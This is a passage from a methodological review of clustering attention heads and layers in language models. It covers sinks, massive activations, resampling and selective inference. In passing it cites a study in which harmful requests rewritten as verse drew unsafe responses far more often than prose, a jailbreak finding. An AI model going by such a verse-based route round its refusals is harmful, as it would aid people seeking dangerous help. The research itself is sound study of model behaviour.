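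For ESM-3, the elbow and the silhouette both indicated three clusters. For ESM-C, the elbow indicated three, but the silhouette was highest at two, with a similar score at three. The researchers chose three because two clusters tended to combine heads that attend to fixed distances with heads that favour certain amino acids. Their groups were:

| Group | Heads in ESM-3 | Heads in ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
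| Attend to fixed distances | 99 | 62 |
| Favour certain amino acids | 43 | 28 |
| Attend to the matching position in the other copy of a repeat | 7 | 12 |

The researchers had already seen these three behaviours in individual attention maps and had designed several features to measure them. The clustering shows that these features can sort the selected heads into groups, but it isn't an independent discovery of the behaviours. The groups also aren't uniform. In ESM-3, 13 of the 43 heads that favour certain amino acids also focus unusually sharply in repeated segments.

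Pomerants and colleagues also tested whether the groups had different means on each feature and found a significant difference for all nine in both models. This doesn't confirm the clusters because, as Schubert explains, such tests are invalid when an algorithm has chosen the groups to make their means differ. If 100 numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an algorithm divides them at 0.5, the means are about 0.25 and 0.75. That difference is about 17 standard errors, which is overwhelming by an ordinary test, although there are no clusters. A better test would use features that weren't used in the clustering.

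### Clustering the maps of each head

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) clustered individual attention maps instead of an average for each head, so one head could have several patterns. The maps came from three versions of StarCoder2, a language model for computer code, with 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads. The models had to fill in missing parts of Java programs, such as names, numbers, operators and line endings.

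The researchers trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, instead of designing features themselves. They treated each attention map of 256 by 256 tokens as an image and took the logarithm of the attention weights, because otherwise the few tokens with very high attention dominated training and the reconstructions failed. During training, they hid half of each map, and the network learned to fill in the missing parts. The trained network summarised each map in 512 numbers.

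The researchers clustered attention maps from ten code tasks and a control with random tokens, using 10,000 inputs for each. On the code tasks, the model's prediction was correct for half of the inputs. The largest model produced 211 million maps, too many to cluster together, so they clustered each head's 110,000 maps separately. They reduced the 512 numbers to eight with UMAP, a method that tries to preserve which items are close neighbours, and then ran HDBSCAN.

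Each head has its own clusters, so cluster 2 of one head may have nothing in common with cluster 2 of another. The method finds how each head's behaviour varies between inputs, but it doesn't sort the heads into types. UMAP can also change how densely the items are packed, and HDBSCAN relies on density, so UMAP could create some of the clusters.

The researchers examined some clusters by eye and found diagonal lines, vertical lines and square patterns, some of which they hadn't seen described before. Maps with diagonals in different places could fall into the same cluster, which would be unlikely with a distance that compares maps cell by cell. But similar squares of different sizes fell into different clusters, so the network's summaries still depended on scale.

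For the control, the researchers drew tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. The maps they show have few recognisable structures. One resembles the diagonal patterns from real code, so a diagonal alone doesn't show that a head has detected something meaningful in the text. The squares didn't appear, so Katzy and colleagues suggest they may indicate meaningful computation. They could also reflect the regular layout of code, which random tokens lack. The comparison rests on a few example maps. Counting how often random and real inputs fell into the same clusters would have given stronger evidence.

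### Predicting errors and removing heads

Katzy and colleagues then tested whether the clusters could predict if the model's output was correct. They recorded which cluster each head's map belonged to for each input, and used these records to train a classifier made of many small decision trees. Its accuracy was between 55% and 70% depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. It was only 55% to 60% for names, text strings and true-or-false values, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model.

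The clusters therefore contain some information about errors, but not much for most tasks. The researchers don't compare the classifier with the probability that the model assigned to its prediction. That probability is available without clustering and might work as well or better.

They next calculated how much each head contributed to the classifier's decisions and disabled selected heads by setting their output to zero. They tested this on 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect predictions. Disabling a few influential heads increased the number of correct line endings by up to 271, or 13.6% of the 2,000 predictions. For text strings, the largest gain was 112.

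Removing more heads eventually made every correct prediction wrong without correcting any of the wrong ones. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened for text strings after removing 100 of the heads that the classifier associated with wrong predictions, or 200 of those it associated with correct ones. For line endings, it took 200 or 400. Removing random heads caused a more gradual decline, so the heads the classifier identified mattered more than most. Katzy and colleagues suggest that removing a few heads reduces competition between mechanisms for the same task, while removing many destroys the last mechanism that works, but they say this needs further research.

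The gain would probably be smaller in normal use, because half of the test predictions were wrong to begin with. Suppose removing some heads corrects 350 of the 1,000 wrong predictions and spoils 79 of the 1,000 correct ones, a net gain of 271. If the model is normally right 80% of the time, the same rates would correct 7.0% of all predictions and spoil 6.3%, so accuracy would rise by only 0.7 percentage points.

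Gains came from removing heads associated with correct predictions as well as heads associated with wrong ones, so a head's importance to the classifier doesn't show whether it helps or harms the model. Disabling a head also removes all its patterns, so the experiment can't show that the pattern in any one cluster caused an error.

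## Finding groups of layers

Layers have a natural order, and a model has only a few dozen of them, so clustering them takes little computation. Researchers group layers by how similarly they distribute attention over the same text. Sorokoletova and colleagues found four such groups in Qwen3-14B and used them as one dimension of their 72-number vectors. Studies of other models have found a similar division, with a few distinctive early layers followed by one large group. However, an attention sink can make layers look alike even if they attend to different words, and one may determine where the largest group in Qwen3-14B starts.

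### From attention profiles to a merge tree

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each layer and prompt, build an attention profile, which is a list with one number per token. The number records how much attention the layer gave to that token during the response.
2. For each prompt, calculate the correlation between the profiles of every two layers. With 40 layers, there are 780 pairs.
3. Average the correlation of each pair over all the prompts.
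4. Convert the averages into distances.
5. Build a merge tree from the distances and cut it into groups.

Comparing layers doesn't require token categories. Two layers that process the same prompt have the same tokens, so the 37th entry of one layer's profile corresponds to the 37th entry of the other's. Profiles from different prompts differ in length, but each pair of layers yields one correlation per prompt, and these correlations can be averaged.

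Ward's method needs Euclidean distances, which can also be computed from correlations averaged over prompts. For one prompt, the squared distance between two layers' scaled profiles is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. The average over all prompts is 2(1 − r̄), where r̄ is the mean correlation. Joining each layer's scaled profiles into one long list, with every prompt weighted equally, would give the same squared distance between the two lists, so √(2(1 − r̄)) is a true Euclidean distance.

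Suppose four layers have these invented average correlations:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Layer 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Ward's method first merges layers 1 and 2, which increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 0.10. Adding layer 3 increases it by another 0.57, and adding layer 0 by another 0.98. Stopping before the last merge gives the groups {0} and {1, 2, 3}, and stopping one merge earlier gives {0}, {1, 2} and {3}. These increases don't determine which grouping is better.

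### The four groups in Qwen3-14B

Sorokoletova and colleagues applied this procedure to the 20 matched pairs of their calibration set and obtained four groups of layers, numbered from 0: {0}, {1–4}, {5–6} and {7–39}.

They chose the cut by inspecting the correlation matrix and the tree, and they report no silhouette or other score for different numbers of groups. They also don't state the distance formula or explain how they built the "accumulated" profiles. Summing the attention over the 50 steps would give the same result as averaging it, because correlation ignores a common factor. But whether the profiles include the first token could matter a great deal, because that token is probably an attention sink.

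Each group is an unbroken run of layers, even though Ward's method can merge layers that aren't adjacent. This is very unlikely to be chance, because only 9,139 of the about 5 × 10²² ways to divide 40 layers into four groups consist of unbroken runs. Attention in this model clearly changes with depth. But gradual change would also produce unbroken runs, so the result doesn't show that the boundaries between groups are sharp.

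The groups were consistent across verse and prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that they reflect the model's architecture and not its inputs. The comparison supports the claim about inputs only for a narrow range of them, because all the prompts were harmful requests and each request appeared in both formats. Ordinary questions, computer code or long documents might give different groups. Attributing the groups to the architecture would require comparing models that share an architecture but differ in their training.

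Liao and Vargas (2024), in *Beyond KV Caching*, measured how similar the layers of Baichuan 7B were to one another at successive points in its training. The earliest layers formed a single group after 0.2 trillion tokens of training text, but had split into two groups by 1.0 trillion. The architecture did not change, so at least one boundary between groups in that model came from training.

### Similar divisions in other models

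Liao and Vargas wanted to save computation by letting several layers use the same attention weights, so they first measured how much the weights differ between layers. They ran six models from the Llama, Baichuan and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They compared the attention maps of every pair of layers by cosine similarity and saw four groups in the plots: layers 0 and 1, layers 2 to 5, all later layers except the last, and the last layer alone.

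*EchoAtt* (Rajabzadeh, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) also used cosine similarity, on film reviews cut to 512 tokens. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers like Qwen3-14B, the first four layers and the last layer had the most distinctive attention.

All three studies found a few distinctive early layers and a large group of similar later ones. Their results differ for the last layer, which belongs to the large group in Qwen3-14B but stands apart in the other two studies. This could be due to the models or the methods. Sorokoletova and colleagues used only the rows for generated tokens, while the other two studies compared whole maps of existing text. The studies also used different measures. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine similarity between two maps can't fall below 0 and is often high even when the maps have little in common.

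*Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. It tested four models on 100 everyday questions and 100 school mathematics problems. After averaging the heads in each layer, it found a divergence of around 0.05 or lower between most pairs of layers. In Llama 3 8B, the first layer differed from the rest on both kinds of input, and the fifth and sixth were always similar. The everyday questions and the mathematics problems differ more than verse and prose versions of the same request, so these results are better evidence that some similarities between layers come from the model rather than the input.

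The result depends on how the heads are combined. When Mu and colleagues compared each head with the head of the same number in the next layer, the average divergence rose to about 0.2, no better than with randomly paired heads. Heads that share a number have no special connection across layers. When they matched each head with the most similar one in the other layer, the divergence fell below 0.1 in most layers. Part of this fall would occur even if the layers were unrelated, because the closest of 32 heads will be closer than a random one. A researcher who wants to keep the heads separate therefore has to match them before comparing layers, and should compare the result with matches made on unrelated data.

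Researchers can also group layers by their weight matrices, as *DOCS* (2025) does, without running the model on any text. These groups don't depend on the choice of prompts. But each layer receives different vectors from the residual stream, so two layers with similar weights can still attend to different tokens.

### What happens when layers share attention

Sorokoletova and colleagues call their four groups "functionally coherent", which suggests that the layers in a group do similar work. Correlated attention is weak evidence for this, because the weights don't show what information a layer moves. Mu and colleagues found that in adjacent layers, the attention weights were much more similar than the queries, keys or values, and that the similarity fell once the weights were applied to the values. The layers drew on similar tokens but extracted different information from them.

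Liao and Vargas's main experiment is a more direct test. They took four or eight consecutive layers and made them all use the attention weights of the first one. If the layers had interchangeable attention, the model's answers would hardly change. The table shows the accuracy of two 32-layer models on school mathematics problems and on MMLU, without any retraining:

| Layers sharing attention | Llama 2 7B, mathematics | Llama 2 7B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, MMLU |
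|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 62.0% |
| 27–30 | 12.4% | 40.6% | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| 23–26 | 11.2% | 39.9% | 45.6% | 61.9% |
| 19–22 | 8.3% | 39.3% | 37.5% | 61.8% |
| 15–18 | 2.2% | 33.8% | 1.4% | 30.2% |

All these layers belong to the large group of similar layers. Sharing attention among layers 27–30 did little harm to MMLU scores, but sharing it among layers 15–18 left Llama 3 8B almost unable to solve mathematics problems and reduced its MMLU score to near the 25% expected from guessing. In Llama 2 7B, sharing attention among layers 3–6 left the model unable to predict text with any reliability.

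Errors in earlier layers pass through more layers afterwards, which explains some of the difference. Even so, the small differences in attention within the group clearly mattered. Mu and colleagues saw the same dependence on depth when they altered the attention of two adjacent layers at a time. The number of layers that needed accurate attention also depended on the task. To keep 90% of its performance, the model needed accurate attention only in the early layers for everyday questions, in the first half of the layers for MMLU, and in most layers for mathematics.

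Rajabzadeh and colleagues retrained a small model, TinyLlama, after making some of its layers share attention. When 41% of the layers shared attention, the model's average score over six tests rose from 40.2 to 41.6. The whole rise came from an 11.7-point gain on one test, while the average of the other five fell slightly. The result shows that a model can learn to work with shared attention, but not whether its layers were interchangeable before retraining.

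In a clustering study, averaging over a large group of layers can hide patterns that occur in only a few of them. The features for Qwen3-14B's fourth group are averaged over 33 layers, so a pattern confined to layers 15–18 would have little effect on them. Splitting the group into three or four runs of consecutive layers would make such patterns easier to detect, but would also add features.

### Where massive activations begin

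The boundary between layers 6 and 7 in Qwen3-14B coincides with the appearance of massive activations, which other researchers found without looking at layer groups. In most current models, one or two early blocks add these extremely large values to a few coordinates of certain tokens' vectors, usually including the first token's. The values remain in the residual stream until a block near the end adds similar values with the opposite sign.

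Sun and colleagues explain how massive activations produce attention sinks. Before each attention block, the model normalises every vector, rescaling it to a fixed length. For example, the invented vectors (3000, 1, −1, 2) and (3000, −2, 3, 1) both become almost exactly (2, 0, 0, 0) when rescaled to a length of 2, with no other entry larger than 0.002. Two tokens with these vectors therefore have nearly the same key in every head. Any head whose queries match that key will attend to both tokens, whatever they mean.

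The first token is especially prone to massive activations because it can attend only to itself. The early attention blocks therefore transform it the same way whatever text follows, which moves its vector towards the direction that a later feed-forward block amplifies. When Sun and colleagues put each of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3-14B's vocabulary in first position, 151,824 developed massive activations.

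They number the attention and feed-forward blocks separately, starting from 1, so the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B have 80 blocks. Layer l, counted from 0, consists of attention block 2l + 1 and feed-forward block 2l + 2. The massive activations appear at block 14 and disappear at block 79:

| Layer | Attention block | Feed-forward block | Massive activations in the attention block's input |
|---|---|---|---|
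| 6 | 13 | 14, which adds them | No |
| 7 | 15 | 16 | Yes |
| 8–38 | 17–77 | 18–78 | Yes |
| 39 | 79, which removes them | 80 | Yes |

An attention block reads the residual stream before adding its output. Layer 6 therefore computes its attention before the massive activations appear, and layer 39 computes its attention before removing them. Only the attention blocks of layers 7–39 receive massive activations, and these layers are exactly the fourth group that Sorokoletova and colleagues found.

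Neither study makes or tests this connection, which is inferred from their separate results. The match could be a coincidence, because all three boundaries lie early in the network. If three boundaries fell at random among the ten earliest positions, there would be a 30% chance that one of them matched the onset. The onset also doesn't explain the boundaries after layer 0 and layer 4, since Sun and colleagues found only one block in Qwen3-14B that introduces massive activations.

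### Checking the link against other models

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same onset in other models in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations appeared in the same layer for questions, mathematics, logic problems and ordinary text, with inputs from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens long. If the onset creates a boundary between layer groups, that boundary should be just as stable.

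Shi and colleagues place the onset at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Sun and colleagues place it at block 14 of the same model, which is in the seventh layer, so the two agree if Shi and colleagues count layers from 1. Qwen3-14B isn't among the models in their list. Their attention maps show sinks in the layers after the onset, as the link requires. But they also mention a sink in the onset layer itself, where attention comes before the feed-forward block that produces the massive activations. That sink must have a different immediate cause, and the change at the onset may be less abrupt than it appears from the block numbers.

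The link also makes a prediction about the last layer. If its attention still receives massive activations, it should resemble the layers before it. If an earlier block has removed them, it should differ. The similarity studies allow a rough check:

| Model | Blocks that remove massive activations | Does the last layer's attention receive them? | Attention in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 79 of 80 | Yes | In the large group |
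| Llama 2 7B | 62 of 64 | No | Different |
| Llama 2 13B | 78 and 79 of 80 | After partial removal | Different |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 of 64 | Yes | Different |

The first three models fit the prediction, but Llama 3 8B doesn't. Its massive activations remain until the final feed-forward block, yet Liao and Vargas found that its last layer had distinctive attention. The comparison is inexact because Liao and Vargas tested the versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B trained for conversation, while Sun and colleagues tested the base versions. The exception still suggests that massive activations are at most one of several causes of the groups.

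Sinks can also exist without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation and measured the share of heads that gave a single early token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In their standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and the share was 46%. With a different normalisation function, the largest activation was only 153, but the share rose to 61%. In such models, the onset of massive activations couldn't be used to predict where the layer groups begin.

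Intervening in the model would be a stronger test. Shi and colleagues weakened the sink by setting selected coordinates of the first token's vector to zero before attention, starting from the onset layer. Repeating the clustering of Qwen3-14B's layers with this change would show whether the boundary after layer 6 weakens too. Shi and colleagues chose the coordinates to which the normalisation gives the largest weights, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of science questions stayed close to its original 87%. When they removed the coordinates with the largest activations instead, accuracy fell to 29%. Such damage would probably change the layer groups for many reasons other than the sink.

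### How one token can dominate the correlation

A sink can produce a high correlation between two layers that otherwise have little in common. Suppose a prompt has five tokens, the first of which is a sink, and three layers have these profiles:

| Layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
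| C | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Apart from the sink, layer A attends mostly to token 2 and layer B mostly to token 5. Layer C divides its attention among tokens 2 to 5 in the same proportions as layer A but has no sink. The correlations are as follows:

| Pair | All tokens | Without token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | −0.53 |
| A and C | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| B and C | −0.35 | −0.53 |

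Layers A and B show why. Each profile has a mean of 0.20, so both layers are 0.60 above the mean at token 1. That token alone contributes 0.36 of the 0.446 total in the sum of products used to calculate the correlation. The other four tokens together contribute only 0.086, so differences there have little effect.

Clustering with all five tokens would group A with B and leave C on its own, while clustering without the first token would group A with C. Both groupings reflect real features of the layers' attention, including whether a layer has a sink. But a researcher who sees only the first grouping could easily conclude that A and B attend to the same words.

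Longer prompts don't solve the problem. Suppose two layers each give half their attention to the first token of a 175-token prompt, and their weights on the other 174 tokens are unrelated, with a standard deviation as large as the mean. The correlation between the two layers' weights is still 0.99. A sink would make 33 consecutive layers look almost identical even if each otherwise attended to different tokens.

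Taking the maximum over heads, as Sorokoletova and colleagues did, makes this worse, because a single head that attends strongly to the first token gives the whole layer a sink. Their layer profiles may therefore be particularly sensitive to sinks if they include the first token.

Cosine similarity has the same weakness. It is also 0.98 for layers A and B, so the similarity between layers reported by Liao and Vargas, and by Rajabzadeh and colleagues, may partly reflect shared sinks. Shared sinks could also explain why Rajabzadeh and colleagues found such similar layers without matching the heads first. If most heads in two layers attend mainly to the first token, almost any pairing of heads will look similar.

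### Clustering again without the sink

The remedy is to remove the sink from every profile and cluster again. The same tokens have to be removed in all layers, including those without a sink, so that the entries still correspond across profiles. The remaining weights don't need to be rescaled to sum to 1, because rescaling a profile doesn't change its correlation with the others.

The first token is the obvious sink to remove, but full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations and may be sinks too. Sun and colleagues' threshold is a reasonable way to find them. A researcher can list every position that receives more than 0.3 of a head's attention on average and remove those that appear in many heads. Both steps should come before the heads are combined. Removing the additional sinks could take out much of the punctuation in verse, which has frequent line breaks, so the clustering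 is worth running twice, once with only the first token removed and once with all the sinks removed.

If the boundary after layer 6 in Qwen3-14B disappeared, the sink would explain why the fourth group is separate. If the boundary remained, that would mean attention to the other tokens also changes at that depth. The large group might also split into smaller ones that the sink had hidden, and each of these could become a separate layer group in the feature vector.

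The strength of the sink can still be useful. A researcher can record it as a separate number for each layer, such as the average attention weight on the first token, and plot it against depth to see where the sink begins and ends.

Another option is to replace the weights with their ranks, which lowers the correlation between layers A and B in the example from 0.98 to 0.11 without removing any tokens. But ranks give the difference between two negligible weights as much influence as the difference between two large ones. Most tokens in a long prompt receive very little attention, so the correlation would depend mainly on noise.

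The choice of groups could also affect how researchers interpret the probes. Sorokoletova and colleagues found that the largest coefficients for distinguishing verse from prose were concentrated in layers 1–6 early in the response, and suggest that the model determines the format there. They calculated these coefficients from unscaled features with a penalty on large coefficients, so features with small values would tend to get small coefficients, even if they would be just as informative after rescaling. If the sink lowers the attention to all other tokens in layers 7–39, those layers could look less important than they are. Comparing the coefficients of rescaled features would show whether the early layers still stand out.

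### When to require adjacent layers

A researcher can restrict the algorithm to merging neighbouring groups, so that layers 3 and 20 can be in the same group only if it also contains every layer between them. With this restriction, there are 9,139 ways to divide 40 layers into four groups. A computer can check all of them and find the one with the lowest within-cluster sum of squares, which avoids the risk that an early merge rules out a better grouping.

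Restricting groups to consecutive layers makes sense if the groups are meant to represent stages of processing, or if they will be used in a way that requires consecutive layers. Rajabzadeh and colleagues needed this restriction because a layer can reuse attention weights only from an earlier layer, and the weights are most likely to fit if that layer is nearby. They kept the distinctive layers at the beginning and end unchanged and divided the rest into runs of equal length. The restriction can also help when there are few prompts, because it prevents distant layers from being grouped by a chance similarity.

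Restricting groups to consecutive layers is a poor choice if the layers alternate between different kinds of attention. In some models, layers that can attend to the whole text alternate with layers limited to nearby tokens. Unrestricted clustering could recover the two kinds, while a restricted algorithm would have to mix them or leave many layers in groups of their own. For such a model, it is better to separate the kinds first and then look for runs of consecutive layers within each.

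Layers should first be clustered without requiring each group to be consecutive, unless there is a clear reason for that restriction. The unbroken runs of layers found in Qwen3-14B are evidence about how attention changes with depth only because the algorithm could also have grouped layers that weren't consecutive.

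## Checking the groups on a small dataset

The layer groups in Qwen3-14B come from only 20 requests, each written once in prose and once in verse. Sorokoletova and colleagues also used this calibration set to tune the language models that labelled the tokens, then applied both the groups and the tuned models to the 2,397 prompts of their main dataset. They report that the groups were consistent across verse and prose but give no figure for the agreement. A researcher can measure how stable the groups are by repeating the clustering on random selections of the 20 requests, but other checks need new prompts or models.

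### What 20 pairs can show

Twenty pairs are enough to establish a pattern that appears in nearly every prompt. Suppose that in all 20 pairs, layer 7's attention correlates more strongly with layer 8's than with layer 6's. If each pair were equally likely to show the stronger correlation with either layer, all 20 would give the same result only about once in 500,000 times.

However, a dataset of 20 pairs may not include rare patterns. If attention behaves differently for 5% of requests, there is a 36% chance that none of those requests is among the 20. The pairs also cover only four areas, with an average of five pairs each: manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

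The calibration set is too small to support conclusions about safety. Seven of the 20 verse prompts (35%, 95% confidence interval 15% to 59%) and six of the 20 prose prompts (30%, 12% to 54%) led to unsafe responses. In the main dataset, the rates were 46.9% for verse and 10.4% for prose, so the large gap the study was meant to explain hardly appears in the calibration set.

The calibration prompts may also differ in kind from the main ones. If they were a random sample of the same population, six or more unsafe responses to 20 prose prompts would occur only about 1.4% of the time. Part of the difference could come from the labelling, since people labelled the calibration responses, while language models labelled the main ones and people checked those labels. Either way, the layer clustering would be worth repeating on a sample of the main dataset.

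### Why tokens don't count as separate observations

The sample of 20 pairs is small, even though it contains thousands of tokens. Tokens in one prompt share its subject, length and wording, and the attention weights in each row depend on one another because they sum to 1. A longer prompt therefore provides more detail about that prompt but very little about others.

A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that would be as informative about an average:

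effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of tokens, m is the number in each pair of prompts, and ρ is the correlation between tokens from the same pair. With 20 pairs of 200 tokens, the 4,000 tokens are equivalent to about 191 independent ones if ρ = 0.1 and about 40 if ρ = 0.5. Longer prompts barely help, because the effective number stays below 20/ρ however many tokens each pair has.

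The two versions of a request aren't independent either, because they ask for the same thing. The safest assumption is that the calibration set has 20 independent observations, one for each pair.

### Resampling whole pairs

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with other prompts by drawing new samples from the existing ones. For the layer groups, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the correlations between the layers for each prompt.
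2. Draw 20 pairs at random, allowing the same pair to come up more than once. Always include both versions of a request.
3. Average the correlations over the drawn prompts, cluster the layers and cut the tree at four groups.
4. Compare the result with the original groups.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times.

Recording the attention takes the most compute, and it happens only once. Each repetition just averages a different selection of the existing tables and then clusters the 40 layers.

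A resample contains about 13 different pairs on average. Each pair is missing from about 36% of resamples, so a boundary between layer groups that depends on one unusual request will tend to disappear in about a third of them. Drawing the 40 prompts separately would understate the variation, because a resample missing the verse version of a request would often still contain the prose version.

The procedure needs a change when clustering responses instead of layers. A response drawn twice is at distance zero from its copy, which can create small, dense clusters that don't exist in the data. It is better to draw half of the requests without replacement, cluster their responses, and compare the results of two such draws on the responses they share.

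A stable result can still be misleading. If nearly every prompt has an attention sink, the sink will affect the layer groups in nearly every resample.

### The adjusted Rand index

Comparing two sets of groups requires a measure that doesn't depend on what the groups are called, since the second group in one result may be the third in another. The adjusted Rand index does this by looking at every possible pair of items and counting how often both results put them together:

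ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that are grouped together in both results. A and B are the numbers of pairs grouped together in the first and second results, and M is their average, (A + B) / 2. E is the number of pairs expected to be together in both by chance, AB / N, where N is the total number of pairs. Identical groups score 1. Random groups of the same sizes score 0 on average, and a negative score means less agreement than expected by chance.

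Suppose a resample gives the layer groups {0–1}, {2–6} and {7–39} instead of the original {0}, {1–4}, {5–6} and {7–39}. The index is very different for the whole model and for its first seven layers:

| | All 40 layers | Layers 0–6 only |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of layers (N) | 780 | 21 |
| Together in the original groups (A) | 535 | 7 |
| Together in the resample (B) | 539 | 11 |
| Together in both (S) | 532 | 4 |
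| Expected by chance (E) | 369.7 | 3.7 |
| Average of A and B (M) | 537 | 9 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.97 | 0.06 |

The high score of 0.97 is mostly due to layers 7–39, which contribute 528 of the 532 shared pairs. Among the first seven layers, where both results place all their boundaries, the agreement is barely better than chance. A result that grouped those seven layers together would still score 0.96 over the whole model, but exactly 0 over those layers alone.

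The index is much more sensitive to shifts in the boundary of the large group. If the resample gave {0}, {1–4}, {5–9} and {10–39}, only one boundary would have moved, by three layers, but the score over all 40 layers would fall to 0.74.

One number is not enough to assess layer groups. A better report gives the index for the early layers separately, and the share of resamples with a boundary at each of the 39 places between neighbouring layers. If a boundary appeared after layer 6 in 98% of resamples and after layer 4 in 55%, only the one after layer 6 would be reliable.

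### Comparing with data that have no groups

Resampling can't show whether the layers fall into groups, because an algorithm can divide continuous data in much the same way every time. A null comparison addresses this by applying the same procedure to data without groups.

Artificial data made by shuffling the tokens separately in every layer would have no correlation between layers, and almost any real model would look highly structured by comparison. A more demanding comparison uses artificial data that keeps the gradual change with depth and removes only the boundaries.

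Suppose attention changes quickly in the early layers and more and more slowly after that, with layer l at the point 1 − e^(−l/3) on a line. There is no abrupt change at any layer, but the four clusters with the lowest within-cluster sum of squares are {0}, {1–2}, {3–6} and {7–39}. Their adjusted Rand index with the groups in Qwen3-14B is 0.98 over all layers and 0.14 over the first seven.

The rate of change in this example is invented, and other rates would move the boundaries. But the example shows that a few small early groups followed by one very large group can arise without any sharp transition. Comparing neighbouring layers would help to distinguish a sharp transition from smooth change. If there is a sharp transition after layer 6, the correlation between layers 6 and 7 should be clearly lower than those between layers 5 and 6 and between layers 7 and 8. If the change is smooth,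 it should lie between them.

Katzy and colleagues used random text as a control for attention maps. Random text can also show which groups appear even when the input has no meaning. If random tokens produced the same four layer groups, the groups would probably have little to do with how the model processes language.

### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

Ordinary tests for differences between clusters, such as those Pomerants and colleagues ran on the heads of protein models, are invalid because the clustering algorithm forms groups that differ, which makes the p-values too small. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups had the same mean.

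Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, measured the effect on 2,000 simulated datasets. Each had 100 points with two features, all drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution, so there were no real groups. They divided each dataset into three clusters and tested two randomly chosen clusters for a difference in means. A valid test would give a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of cases, but the ordinary test gave one far more often.

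Splitting the data doesn't prevent false positives. Gao and colleagues also clustered one part of each dataset, assigned the remaining points to the clusters of their nearest neighbours, and tested only those points. They still found false positives, because each point's own values still determined its cluster. For example, if an algorithm cuts a set of evenly spread numbers in half, cutting a second such set at the same place will also give two halves with different means.

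Gao and colleagues correct the p-value by comparing the data only with other data that would have produced the same two clusters:

p = P(D ≥ d, given that D is in S)

Here d is the observed distance between the cluster centres, and D is the distance that chance would produce if the true means were equal. To find S, the method moves the two clusters together or apart, holds everything else fixed, and finds the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters.

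With two features and distance measured in units of its standard error, the chance that the centres are at least t apart is e^(−t²/2) if the groups do not really differ. For centres 3.0 apart, the ordinary p-value is 0.011, which looks significant. But if the algorithm returns these clusters only when the centres are at least 2.8 apart, which has a probability of 0.020, the corrected p-value is 0.011 / 0.020, or about 0.56. A distance of 3.0 is therefore unremarkable among datasets that produce these clusters. If the centres were 5.0 apart, the corrected p-value would be about 0.0002.

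The difference can be just as large in real data. Gao and colleagues applied Ward's method to measurements of gene activity in 600 immune cells of a single type and cut the tree at three clusters. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all three comparisons, while the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 cells from each of three types, the clusters matched the types almost exactly, and the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷.

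The correction can also miss real differences. In data on the bills and flippers of 107 penguins, it gave a p-value of 0.71 for two clusters of different species that looked clearly separate on a plot. This happens when the observed distance is only just large enough for the algorithm to return the clusters.

Later work extends the method to cases common in attention research. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) adapts it to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) adapts it to testing one feature at a time, as Pomerants and colleagues did.

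The method of Gao and colleagues requires independent items with a known amount of random variation, and attention data don't fit these assumptions well. A researcher could approximate them for responses by clustering only the responses to the verse prompts, so that each request appears once, and estimating the variation from responses left out of the clustering. The 40 layers of one model fit the assumptions less well, because each layer's input includes what earlier layers added to the residual stream. For layer groups, resampling the prompts and repeating the analysis on new text are safer checks than a p-value.

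### Full agreement on the tuning data

Sorokoletova and colleagues tuned their labelling models until the labels fully matched the human ones, so this agreement can't provide an error rate. If a model mislabels a metaphor about the sea, adding a sentence about sea metaphors to its instructions can fix that error without making the model any better at recognising other metaphors. With enough such additions, even poor instructions could produce full agreement on 40 prompts.

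Estimating the error rate requires prompts that played no part in the tuning. Suppose people label 40 fresh prompts and the models make no errors on any of them. The true error rate could still be above zero, since a model that fails on a share p of prompts gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

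For 40 prompts, the approximation gives 7.5% and the exact formula gives 7.2%. The bound assumes that the prompts are independent. If they were 20 pairs, each containing two versions of the same request, and the models always succeeded or failed on both versions, the bound would be about 14%. To bring it down to 1%, people would have to label about 300 independent prompts without finding an error.

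A prompt counts as wrong in these rates if it contains any labelling error. A per-token error rate would be more useful for judging the attention features, but the prompts would still be the independent units.

### Keeping the test data separate

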